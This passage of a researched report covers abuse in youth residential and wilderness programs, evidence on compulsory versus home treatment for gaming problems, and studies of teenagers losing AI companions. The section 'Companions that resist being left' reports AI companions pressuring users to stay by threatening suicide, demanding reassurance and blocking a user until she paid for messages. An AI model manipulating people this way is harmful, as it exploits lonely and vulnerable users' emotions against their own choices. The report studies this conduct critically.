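Unlike the trainers in Nanning and Zhengzhou, nobody at Trails beat anyone that night, so a rule against hitting children wouldn't have saved the boy. The counsellors seem to have been mostly following the program's routine, including regular checks. The routine itself was dangerous because Trails used a piece of camping equipment to keep children from getting up. The boy's attempt to sleep outside it was the best warning the staff received, but the protocol required them to put him back.

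Civil lawsuits against the business make wider complaints. Justice Law Collaborative (2025), a law firm acting for plaintiffs, sued Trails and the company Family Help & Wellness in November 2024. In June 2025 it filed a second suit that also named Asheville Academy, a related program for girls. The second suit alleges that the defendants misled parents, charged exorbitant fees and fostered a highly abusive environment. No court had ruled on these claims when the firm announced the suit.

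### Treatment centres that live on public money

Trails sold its services to families, but much of the American industry sells to the government. The Senate Finance Committee spent two years investigating four large operators: Universal Health Services, Acadia Healthcare, Devereux Advanced Behavioral Health and Vivant Behavioral Healthcare. They run residential treatment facilities, which are supposed to stabilise children with acute psychiatric or behavioural problems during a short stay and then send them home.

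According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Investigation Exposes Systemic Taxpayer-Funded Child Abuse and Neglect*, published in June 2024, children in these facilities suffered physical, sexual and verbal abuse, and many didn't get the treatment the government was paying for. Some facilities used restraint or seclusion (confining a child alone) every day. When inspectors found a problem, the operator would fix it at that facility but not at its others. The committee added in a follow-up letter that a significant share of the foster children in such facilities had no demonstrated need for psychiatric care.

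In a passage quoted in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Senate report*, the committee called the harm "the direct, causal result of an operating model" that rewards companies for raising revenue and margins. A facility receives a fixed amount per child per day, so it earns more by filling beds and spending less on staff, and it loses no money when a child gets worse unless someone outside notices.

The evidence isn't strong enough to justify the word "causal", however. The committee investigated four companies that it had reason to worry about and didn't compare them with operators paid differently. Brown's survey had found no clear difference in mistreatment between government and private facilities. She also describes Justice Department investigations into facilities run or largely sponsored by state and local governments. At one, staff tied children up and shackled them to poles in public.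 At another, staff routinely broke the jaws of young people who showed disrespect. Profit can give an operator a reason to spend less on care, but staff have also abused children where there was no profit motive.

### Conditions that American and Chinese programs share

The training camp in Nanning where Deng Senshan was sent and the cabin at Lake Toxaway had different methods and staff and operated under different laws, but at each a boy died within a day of arriving. Both boys' families had chosen the program. Several conditions recur in programs in both countries, and they explain different parts of the harm.

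The most basic reason abuse recurs is that the person who pays for a program isn't the person in it. A business that treats its customers badly normally loses them, but a teenager in New Jersey couldn't leave. Kutz describes a behaviour modification program that held him for four years from the age of 14 and restrained him more than 250 times, for reasons that included any reluctance to take part. After he turned 18 and was legally an adult, staff restrained him on 26 separate days, at least twice for more than 12 hours.

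Whether the payer is a parent matters less. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, supplied 95% of Devereux's revenue from residential treatment, and in three of Kutz's eight cases the state had placed the child or helped decide on the placement. Distant government officials may be an even worse check than a parent, since they have no particular reason to worry about one child.

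Parents often choose a program based on what the seller tells them. GAO investigators called ten programs and four referral services, posing as parents of troubled teenagers. A Montana boarding school accepted a fictitious daughter after a half-hour phone call. One referral service promised to find the best school for each child but recommended the same Missouri boot camp for three different fictitious children. Its owner didn't disclose being married to the boot camp's owner. In earlier cases, GAO had also found program leaders who falsely claimed qualifications in therapy or medicine.

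Once a child is inside, the program controls much of what the payer hears. In Chongqing an instructor made Li Yu rewrite a letter home, and in Oregon the therapist carried Katherine Gibbons's letters to and from her parents. A therapist who carries letters may not censor them, but the teenager can't complain about that therapist in private. The Senate committee also found that facilities often failed to maintain children's ties with their communities. Restricted contact can't explain the deaths of Deng or the boy at Trails, neither of whom had time to write to anyone, but it matters more when harm builds slowly. The boy who died in Arizona in 1998 had complained of chest pain for weeks, long enough for a parent or an outside doctor to act if the complaint reaches one.

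His complaint did reach a nurse, who dismissed it. Staff disbelieved sick teenagers in three of the five deaths in the table, and Ling Ling's teachers in Zhengzhou apparently made the same mistake. This disbelief is the best documented of the shared conditions. Decent people might make the same mistake, because teenagers who hate a program have a reason to invent a stomach ache, and staff who assume every complaint is false may be right most of the time.

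Suppose that 99 of every 100 complaints of illness are false. Staff who dismiss them all will be right 99% of the time, but one sick child will have to keep hiking. If they believed every complaint, the result would be 99 unnecessary rests and some unnecessary trips to a doctor. Harsher programs make this problem worse, because hunger, heat and exhaustion give residents more reason to fake an illness and also make them more likely to become ill.

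Better staff would help, but poor training is only part of the problem. In the Pennsylvania death of 2006, the facility had the boy's asthma on file, and its own manual warned that restraint could cut the oxygen supply of young people with asthma. The three employees who held him down told investigators that they hadn't known of any condition to consider. The facility had failed to get the information to the people using force. Lack of money can cause such failures. County officials in one state told Brown that trouble was most likely in six-bed group homes, where the state generally paid too little to hire skilled people or train and supervise them. But the nurse in Arizona and the psychiatrist in charge at Linyi both had professional training.

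Programs also tend to treat resistance as the problem they were hired to cure. The 15-year-old who died in 2000 had a head injury and behavioural difficulties, and the program treated his refusal to return to a campsite as an offence. In New Jersey, reluctance alone could get a young person restrained. Teenagers in these programs learn to act grateful, which makes it harder for anyone, including a well-meaning therapist, to find out how they are doing.

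It is less clear whether these American programs made release depend on obedience, as an institution in Henan did when it told a music student she could leave once she had forgotten her boyfriend. But the way programs were paid makes it more likely. Kutz found that boarding schools' contracts could require stays of 21 months or more, and that parents could extend a wilderness stay beyond the usual minimum of 28 days for an additional fee. When a program advises parents on whether their child is ready to come home, it has a financial interest in recommending a longer stay.

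These conditions don't make abuse inevitable. The hospital camp in Hunan was a closed facility that allowed only supervised calls, and over one week its staff recorded nothing worse than a quarrel. Investigators picked most of the American cases because a child had died or suffered abuse, and programs without such harm may have shared many of the same features. A proper test would compare, for example, injury and complaint rates in otherwise similar programs that do and don't allow private phone calls. Without such a test, the conditions are best understood as removing ordinary protections. A careless or cruel employee can work anywhere, but a child at a day school goes home in the afternoon and can tell someone.

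### Licences and inspections

Outside inspectors could provide some of that missing protection. In the United States, states are mainly responsible for this oversight, and Brown found large gaps in it. Private boarding schools and academies went unlicensed more often than other private facilities. Of the 33 states that answered all three of her surveys, 15 had no agency with the authority or responsibility to license these schools. Agencies in six states exempted religious facilities. Federal agencies had no authority over private programs that took only children whose parents had placed them there and paid for their care.

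Operators could use these gaps by choosing what to call their programs. In Texas, a program that called itself a treatment centre or therapeutic camp needed a licence, but the same program could avoid the licensing agency by calling itself a boarding school. Chinese companies did much the same by registering as counselling firms or study centres.

Inspectors might rarely visit even licensed facilities. Three of the four states that Brown's team visited were missing their targets for annual visits, and an operator in California said that inspectors had sometimes come only once in five years. Reviewing paperwork is a poor substitute for visiting. Justice Department officials who visited one facility found students being taught in cages, which they thought an administrative review would have been unlikely to reveal.

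States were also reluctant to close bad facilities. Maryland officials said that closing one is very disruptive for its residents, and that they might hesitate to do it if the residents had nowhere else to go. Some state agencies didn't routinely tell others when they had suspended or revoked a licence, although almost every state sent some children to facilities in other states.

Brown's figures describe 2006, when some states were already tightening their rules. Utah, which had more than a quarter of the country's registered wilderness programs, had only recently begun to license them. But in 2024 the Senate committee still found a "patchwork" of oversight that let problems persist for years.

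Trails Carolina's licence didn't stop the program from putting alarms on bivies. After the death, though, a single department could halt admissions, remove the children and close the business, and it did so within months. When parents complained about Chongqing Fumiao, each office said the company was someone else's responsibility. Licensing seems to have made the official response much better in North Carolina, but to prevent the death, someone would have had to look at the sleeping arrangements beforehand and ask what would happen if a child panicked.

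### The industry's replies, and the people who were helped

Program operators object that critics judge all programs by the worst ones. On the day the Senate report came out, the National Association for Behavioral Healthcare praised its members' "often life-saving" care and complained that the committee had ignored it (*NABH Comments on the Critical Role of Youth Residential Treatment Facilities*, 2024). *Senate Investigation Slams Residential Treatment Centers for Children as 'Warehouses of Neglect'* (Fitzgerald and Tiano, 2024) reports that Universal Health Services called such harm extremely rare, and that Senator Ron Wyden, who led the investigation, accepted that good centres exist.

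The operators have a point about fairness. Brown, whose testimony is otherwise damning, thought that mistreatment in most facilities might be infrequent and due to isolated circumstances. She also considered residential care important for young people who can't live safely at home because they might run away or hurt themselves. But this doesn't help parents tell a good program from a bad one, since both will have an appealing website and confident staff on the phone.

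Private accrediting bodies are supposed to solve that problem by inspecting programs against their own standards, which can be higher than a state's. Some states accept accreditation in place of a licence, but officials from one accrediting organisation told Brown that they didn't always inform the state when they suspended or limited a facility's accreditation. Membership of a trade group offered even less assurance. One national association for such programs told Congress that state licensing was important because the field couldn't yet certify its members' integrity itself.

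Programs also defend themselves with safety figures. Michael Gass, the industry-funded researcher, told an insurer that wilderness therapy was "safer" than usual care. Comparisons of injury rates depend on who counts the injuries and which programs agree to be counted, and for deaths the numbers are too small for any one program's record to prove much. If 1,000 teenagers have gone through a program and none has died, the highest risk of death per stay, $p$, that is still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is given by

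$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.003$$

Even if none of a program's 1,000 clients has died, the risk could still be as high as about three deaths per 1,000 stays, which would be terrible for a treatment lasting a few months. A parent would learn more from how often staff restrain children, how they respond to reports of illness, and whether children can speak privately with someone outside the program.

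Former residents disagree about their programs, and there's no reason to think either side is lying. GAO acknowledged that many people report good results from certain kinds of program. Most of the distressed clients in Harper and colleagues' wilderness records had better scores when they left, and some may have been glad they went. One girl can make her first real friends in a program whose instructor frightens another girl.

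Such thanks are evidence about benefit, which has to be weighed against the alternatives, but they aren't evidence against a particular complaint of abuse. If staff are accused of holding a boy face down until he couldn't breathe, his roommate's good experience in the program is irrelevant to the inquiry.

### A law that ordered a study

Congress took up the problem again in December 2024, when the *Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 373 votes to 33. The trade association NATSAP supported it. The law is much milder than its name suggests. As excerpted in the National Academies' *Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act*, it required the health secretary to seek a contract within 45 days with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of youth residential programs. The first report is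 due within three years, with another every two years for a decade.

The study would fill many of the gaps GAO complained of in 2007. It must establish how common abuse, neglect and deaths are, who pays for the programs and which ones escape licensing. It must also identify data on restraint, seclusion and length of stay, and on whether young people can remain safely in school and at home at least a year after discharge. The law covers residents up to age 21 in wilderness programs, boot camps, boarding schools and treatment centres, but only in places that serve young people with a history or diagnosis of a disorder or disability. A camp that took only heavy chatbot users might argue that it is not covered, because no diagnostic manual lists a disorder of chatbot use.

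The Act creates no safety standards, inspections or penalties, and the study it requires has stalled. The 45-day deadline passed in February 2025. NATSAP said in its *Statement on Implementation of the Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act Study* that it understood the health department was "unable to initiate the study" for the time being. By late 2026 there was no public sign that the study had begun, and the first report is due in December 2027.

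Draft legislation from the Senate Finance Committee would go further for treatment facilities. It would establish annual state surveys and state licensing requirements, and give the independent agencies that protect people with disabilities better access to facilities and their records. It would also have GAO study how operators market themselves. GAO investigators had called programs 18 years earlier, posing as parents.

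## Do voluntary treatments given at home do better than compulsion?

The best argument for forcing treatment on people is that those who most need it often don't want it. Lindenberg, Kindt and Szász-Janocha (2022), in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Intervention in Preventing Gaming Disorder*, note that people with persistent gaming or internet problems show little motivation to seek help. A boy who games until dawn may refuse to see a therapist, but if his parents send him to a closed program, he will at least attend. Attending against his will may not help him, and researchers have studied the effects of forced treatment far more in drug users and offenders than in gamers.

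### Compulsory drug treatment

*The Effectiveness of Compulsory Drug Treatment* (Werb, Kamarulzaman and colleagues, 2015) reviews nine studies of people who had no choice about being treated, covering 10,699 people in all. It leaves out drug courts, which let offenders choose between treatment and punishment.

| Result of compulsory treatment | Who received it |
|---|---|
| No significant difference from the comparison group | Heroin users in China; American veterans; people in Bangkok who injected drugs |
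| Unclear, with no comparison group | Women in Swedish residential care; drug users in Chongqing |
| More reoffending | Prisoners in Taiwan; drug offenders in Kansas |
| Some benefit | Probationers in Dallas; women offenders in Oregon |

The two favourable results are weaker than they look. In Dallas, courts sent 406 people to a six-month residential program. Within two years, 21% of those who completed it were back in custody, compared with 30% of those who dropped out and 23% of a random sample of other probationers. But people who complete a program probably differ from those who drop out, so a fair comparison has to count everyone who entered:

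$$\frac{290 \times 0.21 + 116 \times 0.30}{406} \approx 0.24$$

That is almost the same as the rate for probationers who never went. In Oregon, women who had stayed in treatment longer were less likely to use drugs in the first week after leaving, but this may only be because women who were already doing well stayed longer.

The unfavourable results have problems too. In Taiwan, 33% of prisoners who went through a compulsory program were later reimprisoned, compared with 5% of a comparison group. The comparison group had gone to prison before the program existed, so changes in policing could explain some of the gap. In Kansas, offenders sent to treatment reoffended more than those sent to court services but no more than those on ordinary probation.

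Three of the nine studies compared compulsory and voluntary treatment, and volunteers did clearly better in only one. In Bangkok, people who had entered treatment voluntarily were more likely to stop injecting for at least a year, whereas compulsory detention was associated only with shorter breaks followed by relapse. In the Chinese study, 98% of heroin users relapsed within a year, and whether they had volunteered made no significant difference. Among the American veterans, 61% of those ordered into treatment were in remission after one year, compared with 44–48% of the others. But those ordered into treatment had started with milder problems, and after five years the groups were about equal.

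Werb and colleagues conclude that governments should prioritize voluntary treatment. That seems right, because taking away someone's freedom needs a justification and these studies don't provide one. But the studies also don't show that voluntary treatment works better, and eight of the nine didn't deal adequately with differences between the groups.

*Providing substance use disorder treatment in correctional settings* describes a much larger review, in which Parhar and colleagues examined 129 studies of treatment for offenders and found mandated treatment largely ineffective and voluntary treatment effective. This doesn't settle the matter, because volunteers usually want to change, which would help them in any program. A better test would start with reluctant people, randomly assign some to compulsory treatment, and give the rest an open offer of the same care.

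Compulsory programs can also get credit for benefits that compulsion didn't cause. Early evaluations of an involuntary program in New South Wales were encouraging, but *Mandatory treatment for methamphetamine use in Australia* suggests that patients may have benefited because they got more medical, nursing and social care than voluntary patients usually do. Psychiatric patients who live at home under a compulsory treatment order don't clearly benefit from the order either. *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* cites a 2018 review of 41 studies that found no consistent evidence that such orders prevent readmission or shorten hospital stays.

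Most of the people in this research were adults, and many were addicted to drugs that cause physical dependence. A fifteen-year-old gamer might respond to compulsion better or worse than a heroin user, but the research gives no particular reason to expect that compulsion would help the gamer.

### Boot camps and forced transport

The Chinese training schools added military discipline to compulsion. American prison authorities had done the same with offenders since 1983, in boot camps with drill, uniforms, shaved heads and push-ups as punishment. *Effects of Correctional Boot Camps on Offending* (Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell, 2003) pooled 43 comparisons of such camps with other sentences. The average odds ratio was 1.02, where a figure above 1 favours the camps. At that ratio, if half of the comparison group reoffended, 49.5% of the camp group would. Juvenile camps did slightly worse than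 adult ones.

Most of the comparison groups were in jail, prison or another residential facility, so the result is mainly evidence about military discipline rather than confinement. In three studies the comparison group was on probation, and that comparison is closer to a family's choice between a camp and treatment at home. The camps did considerably worse in those three studies, although Wilson and colleagues advise giving little weight to so few.

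They also found some sign that therapy helps. Camps that emphasised treatment had an average odds ratio of 1.10, against 0.90 for those that emphasised discipline, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Juvenile camps without counselling did significantly worse than those with it, but only three had none. None of this research measured gaming, but it is evidence against the idea that shouting and push-ups teach teenagers self-control that lasts after they leave.

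In the United States, some parents pay escorts to take an unwilling teenager to a program, so compulsion can begin at home. Two men had brought the 12-year-old who died at Trails Carolina to the program from New York. Even a careful comparison of escorted and willing clients would be hard to interpret, because parents presumably hire escorts for the teenagers who resist most. Clients' answers before discharge would also be unreliable, so someone unconnected with the program would have to interview both groups long afterwards.

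### Cognitive behavioural therapy for men living at home

Researchers have tested treatments given at home more rigorously. The most common is CBT, which Ding and Li describe in three stages. The therapist first helps the patient cut down gradually and plan a week that includes offline activities. They then look for what triggers the overuse and challenge the thoughts that excuse it ("I'll only play one more round"). In the last stage, they work on problems that may have led to the overuse, such as depression or trouble at work, and prepare for relapses.

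Klaus Wölfling and colleagues tested a version of this in Germany and Austria in a trial published in 2019. They randomly assigned 143 men with gaming or internet addiction to immediate treatment or a waiting list. The treatment was 15 weekly group sessions and up to eight individual ones. According to NEJM Journal Watch, group sessions lasted 100 minutes and individual sessions 60, so a patient who attended them all received 33 hours of therapy while living at home.

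By the end, 50 of the 72 treated men (69%) were in remission, meaning that they scored below the threshold for addiction on a questionnaire, compared with 17 of the 71 men on the waiting list (24%). According to DFG's *Effects of a manualized Short-term treatment of Internet and Computer game Addiction*, the final report for the German agency that funded the trial, treated men had a "9.46-fold better chance" of reaching a healthy score. That figure is a ratio of odds. The share of men in remission was about three times as high with treatment, which is still impressive. Treated men also did better on depression and everyday functioning.

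It's less clear how long the benefits lasted. Jason Mallo, who reviewed the trial for The Carlat Report, notes that researchers had six-month follow-up results for only half of the treated group, of whom 81% (29 of 36 men) were in remission. If all of the other 36 had relapsed, the rate for the whole group would be 40%. The researchers didn't follow the waiting-list group for as long, so there is nothing to compare either figure with.

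DFG reports that dropout was high, partly because many men who had come for help were very ambivalent about group therapy or unwilling to commit to a trial. The study itself also created obstacles, since patients had to wait until there were enough people to form a group, and some refused to let researchers film their sessions. The report recommends starting with motivational interviewing, in which a therapist helps patients work out their own reasons for changing, and offering online counselling during the wait. A clinic could try both before anyone concludes that such patients have to be locked in.

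The men were also 26 years old on average. Teenagers may respond less well.

### Short courses for teenagers at school

In a 2022 trial, Lindenberg and colleagues tested whether a much shorter course could stop problems from getting worse. They screened 5,549 students aged 12 to 18 in and around Heidelberg, Germany, and enrolled 422 whose answers suggested they were at risk. They randomly assigned whole schools, so 167 students got four 90-minute group sessions based on CBT and 255 got only questionnaires and interviews.

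Over 12 months, symptoms fell by 39.8% in the CBT group and 27.7% in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the improvement happened without any treatment. Even the remaining 12 percentage points may overstate the course's effect, because the CBT students had higher risk scores when they enrolled (29.1 against 26.2) and regression to the mean could have lowered their scores more.

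The course didn't clearly prevent new disorders either. Interviewers assessed 211 students who had started without a disorder and found six new cases in each group, although the control group was larger. Six cases per group are too few to prove much. The researchers had expected far more because earlier estimates came from questionnaires, which evidently identify many teenagers whom an interviewer wouldn't diagnose.

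The same team published a tougher test in September 2026. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Media Literacy for Prevention of Gaming Disorder* (Lindenberg, Kewitz and colleagues, 2026) compared CBT with a control course of the same length on subjects such as privacy settings, cyberbullying and the risks of games. Any advantage for CBT therefore couldn't be due to the attention, being in a group or the time out of class. Local teachers, social workers and school psychologists taught both courses to 1,793 students in 44 schools. About 22% of the CBT group and 24% of the media literacy group were missing from the study a year later.

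| Average symptom score | Before | 12 months after CBT | 12 months after media literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students (1,793) | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| High-risk students (205) | 23.7 | 14.7 | 17.7 |

Among all students, the difference between the courses could be due to chance. Among the 205 at high risk, CBT did better by 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55), so the true benefit could be moderate or almost nothing. This difference appeared on only one of the questionnaires. The team points out that it was the longest and most detailed, which may be why it detected a difference that the others missed, but the result could also be due to chance.

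High-risk students in the media literacy group improved by six points, two-thirds as much as the CBT group. Some of that improvement must be regression to the mean. Students rated media literacy higher, at 7.4 out of 10 against 6.6 for CBT, even though high-risk students improved less with it, so satisfaction is a poor guide to which program works.

These courses are cheap and seem fairly safe. Among the high-risk students with complete scores, 2 of the 56 in the CBT group got reliably worse over the year. But the participants were ordinary students who attended school, and few of their parents would have been considering a residential program.

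### Family therapy and the wider evidence

CBT has the strongest evidence of any treatment for problem gaming, according to the September 2026 overview by Nagata and colleagues, who rate the certainty of that evidence as low to moderate. It is also the most studied treatment, and it may not work better than the others. Harpas and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 21 treatment studies found no significant difference between CBT and other approaches. Overall, symptoms fell a great deal and were still lower after three months, which is as far as many studies go.

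Some pooled effects are so large that they are hard to believe. In 2023, Lo and colleagues combined 34 studies of treatments for internet-related problems and found an effect size of 1.79, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. They also found signs of publication bias, which occurs when disappointing results are less likely to be published.

Another 2025 meta-analysis covered by the overview, by Ock and colleagues, found a much larger effect in young adults (1.14) than in adolescents (0.45). The effect in young adults is close to the German trial's result on its main questionnaire (1.19). A parent who expects that trial's result for a fifteen-year-old will probably be disappointed.

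Ock and colleagues also list among the effective treatments multidimensional family therapy, in which therapists work with the teenager, with the parents, and with the whole family together. Ding and Li note that some family treatments try to improve how the family gets on instead of targeting the gaming directly. The Thai results for parent training also support involving the family. However, Nagata and colleagues report that adding parents to a CBT program may help keep teenagers in treatment but doesn't consistently reduce symptoms further. Involving parents may help most when the teenager is getting little other help.

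Research on parenting gives another reason for caution about force. In studies covered by the overview, teenagers with controlling parents had more gaming problems, even after allowing for how often they played. One explanation is that teenagers with little say over their own lives turn to games for a sense of independence, and a closed institution would give them even less say. But parents may also become controlling because their teenagers won't stop playing. Simple restrictions on use had no meaningful association with problem use, so parents who turn off the internet at ten are probably not making things worse.

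### Quitting or cutting down

Restrictive programs require abstinence, at least during the stay, but the home treatments mostly don't. The German trial aimed to restore normal internet use, and a Korean group course that Ding and Li describe had teenagers monitor their time online, set a target and practise keeping to it.

A teenager can also give up a game entirely while living at home. Trials of home treatment show that people can improve while aiming for moderate use, but they don't show that moderation works better than quitting, because none included a group assigned to quit.

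There are good arguments for each. A complete ban on gaming is simple, and a boy who has repeatedly failed to stop after an hour may find it easier to follow. But he needs a computer for school and will have one for the rest of his life, so he eventually has to learn to use it without opening the game. Most people could avoid the problem by quitting one activity and keeping the device. Someone attached to an AI companion could delete that app and still use a chatbot for homework, although separating the two uses would be harder if the companion and the homework helper were the same chatbot.

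People who aim to cut down may not cut down by much. In a 2024 review covered by the overview, Colder Carras and colleagues found that programs to promote healthier technology use reduced gaming by an average of 19 minutes a day and social media use by 41 minutes. A 19-minute cut would be about 15% for the students in the 2026 German trial, who averaged 2.1 hours of gaming a day. Most of the programs in the review were for young people in general, who had less reason to change than patients do.

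Reducing gaming time may be the wrong goal anyway. A boy who stops gaming but lies in bed all day has still met a goal of abstinence. Nagata and colleagues warn that people who spend less time gaming don't always do better at school or with friends, and that trials measure those outcomes less consistently than gaming time.

### Teenagers who refuse treatment

The trials compared home treatment with waiting lists, questionnaires or media literacy lessons, but not with a camp or a residential centre. Nagata and colleagues mention no such comparison in their summaries of 15 reviews of prevention and treatment. The nearest evidence comes from the Thai study of a camp and parent training and the RedCliff Ascent study of wilderness therapy, but neither assigned families at random. So home treatment has much better evidence than restrictive programs, but that doesn't prove it works better for the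 same teenager.

Voluntary treatment might not work as well for severe cases. The German trial turned away men who had high depression scores or needed medication, although about half of those it accepted had mild to moderate depression. The irritable or violent patients whom Japanese child psychiatrists see are also unlikely to turn up for 15 weekly group sessions. Researchers could include more difficult cases than they usually do. For the randomised trial in *Relapse prevention therapy for internet gaming disorder*, André, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2023) recruited teenagers who had come to three Swedish child psychiatry units for a first appointment.

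A family whose son refuses to see anyone still has options short of force. His parents can take classes without his consent, and a therapist can begin by asking what he wants instead of demanding that he stop. These steps cost little, and parents can abandon them if they fail. Sending him away is expensive, carries a small risk of terrible harm and may make him trust his parents less. It makes sense to try the home treatments first, even without a trial comparing the two.

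A boy in immediate danger needs emergency psychiatric care, even if he refuses it. The hardest case is a boy who is in no immediate danger but has refused every offer of treatment for a year and hardly leaves his room. The trials of home treatment didn't include boys like him because they wouldn't take part, and the research on compulsion is mostly about adults who used drugs. So nobody can tell his parents with any confidence whether forcing him into treatment would help.

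## What happens when someone attached to an AI companion loses it?

A restrictive program takes away a gamer's games on the first day. If it did the same with an AI companion, some teenagers would lose the thing they confide in most. Nobody seems to have followed such teenagers through a program. The closest evidence comes from research on what users wrote when companies removed or changed their companions, often with little warning.

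### How this attachment differs from gaming

Gamers and companion users describe many of the same troubles, such as lost sleep, falling grades, and deleting an app only to reinstall it. They differ more in what they would lose by stopping. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. When these teenagers explained why they had started, they mentioned coping, loneliness or mental health about four times as often as creativity or boredom. One had made a character to act as a father, and another had thought of a character as a girlfriend for months.

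The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", so the sample largely leaves out contented users.

The contrast with gaming has limits. If all of a lonely boy's friends are in a multiplayer game, taking it away cuts him off from real people, which deleting a chatbot doesn't. But he probably hasn't typed his secrets into the game, and it doesn't comfort him by bringing them up later, as a chatbot can.

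Parents may not know that a chatbot plays this role. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in Reddit forums for teenagers and for parents. One teenager with no family to confide in described having only "my thoughts, and ChatGPT". Parents mentioned children using AI for emotional support less often than teenagers did. The two groups weren't from the same families, so the gap could partly reflect which parents post on Reddit. Still, a father who confiscates a phone to stop his daughter "wasting time" could be taking away emotional support he doesn't know she relies on.

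Attachment isn't necessarily harmful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They looked for signs of overreliance, such as difficulty leaving a conversation or handing important decisions to the companion. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but the researchers could see harm in only 12 (10.5%). The true figure may be higher, because a transcript can't show harm that the user never mentions. Even so, a program that treated every attached user as harmed would probably be wrong about many of them.

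A companion can also be harder to avoid than a game, because it may be the same chatbot that a teenager uses for homework. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 young adults who had dated AI companions. Six of them had dated general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so blocking a companion app wouldn't have separated them from their partners.

### Companions that resist being left

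Chen and Hiniker's participants were 18 to 25 when their relationships began, and ten of the 16 relationships were ongoing. Each participant gave an interview of about an hour. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to questions about moments such as a bedtime conversation or a task they had done together.

One 21-year-old tried to break up with her Character.AI companion because it had become possessive. It replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the reply scared her, and she is now afraid to try another relationship with an AI. A second woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, no matter how often she swore she did. A third woman's companion would block her after an argument. She used up her free messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more.

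Some replies were gentler. When one woman said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion said this might be good for her, then added that she would always have it. She later decided to delete the app after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should delete it.

Chen and Hiniker argue that companies design companions to hold on to their users. Their interviews are better evidence that companions do this than that companies intend it. One character threatened suicide, but a user had made it and based it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the role. An argument with a companion that ended at a paywall is more suspicious, because the company earned money from it. The participants also aren't typical users, since Chen and Hiniker recruited them through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese app RedNote, and by contacting people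 who had posted publicly about their AI relationships.

In a larger study of 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers, Namvarpour and colleagues found a user who felt similar guilt about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. This user, too, knew the chatbot wasn't real. Games can also pressure players to return, but the girl at Muju worried about losing hearts in a Facebook game, not about hurting anyone's feelings.

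A counsellor is therefore unlikely to help such a teenager by saying that the companion is only software, because the teenager usually knows that already and feels guilty anyway.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's developer tightened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the old version.

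*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from before and after the removal, drawn from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts, as a share of the daily average | 25% | 38% |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
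| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 | 321 |

Users wrote about heartbreak and rejection, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The mood of the forums stayed worse for most of the month. The mood didn't worsen in the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year can't explain the change.

It's harder to say how many people the removal hurt. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose fivefold, but that amounts to roughly 50 more posts than the 13 or so expected among the 9,721 later posts at the earlier rate. The mix of people posting probably changed as well, since users who had been quietly content had a new reason to write. When the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the loss of the companion. Some users were grieving, but many more seem to have been angry customers.

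The data stop at the end of February, before the company restored the old version, so they can't show whether users recovered when they got their companions back. No one measured the same users' sleep, work or mental health before and after, either.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether letting users return to the old version of their companion would help. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, on a 100-point scale. Users who imagined that their companion had turned cold averaged 51, or 39 if the company let them return to the old version. Users who imagined no change, and no option to go back, averaged 8. People may be poor judges of how they would feel, but the result suggests that the option to return would lessen users' grief without ending it.

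Other users lost a companion for good when the app Soulmate closed. Nguyen and colleagues note that some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. How they coped depended partly on what they thought they had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research by Jaime Banks in which some users saw the companion as portable and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while others saw it as bound to the app and mourned it as a death.

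### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), Character.AI set 25 November 2025 as the date from which minors could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters. Of the three companies' removals, this is the one researchers know least about, but it most resembles a restrictive program because it applied specifically to young people and didn't require their agreement.

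Much of the evidence on Character.AI's teenage users predates the change. Namvarpour and colleagues collected the 318 posts between January 2023 and April 2025, when the company was adding stricter filters but still admitted 13-year-olds. The larger collection of 3,930 posts includes reactions to age restrictions. One user said an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they had now lost access because they were a minor. Several users wanted apps to block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users without shutting them out. Another user stopped using a platform that had asked for a face scan because they feared exposing personal information.

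That collection also shows how it can feel to lose access suddenly. One user woke up to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. Some copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. One said that a character rebuilt on a different service wouldn't feel like the same companion, and another used an AI coding tool to build a private substitute because waiting for access was unbearable. These are striking cases from a study in which Namvarpour and colleagues began with 895,600 posts, and an outage presumably didn't bother most users much.

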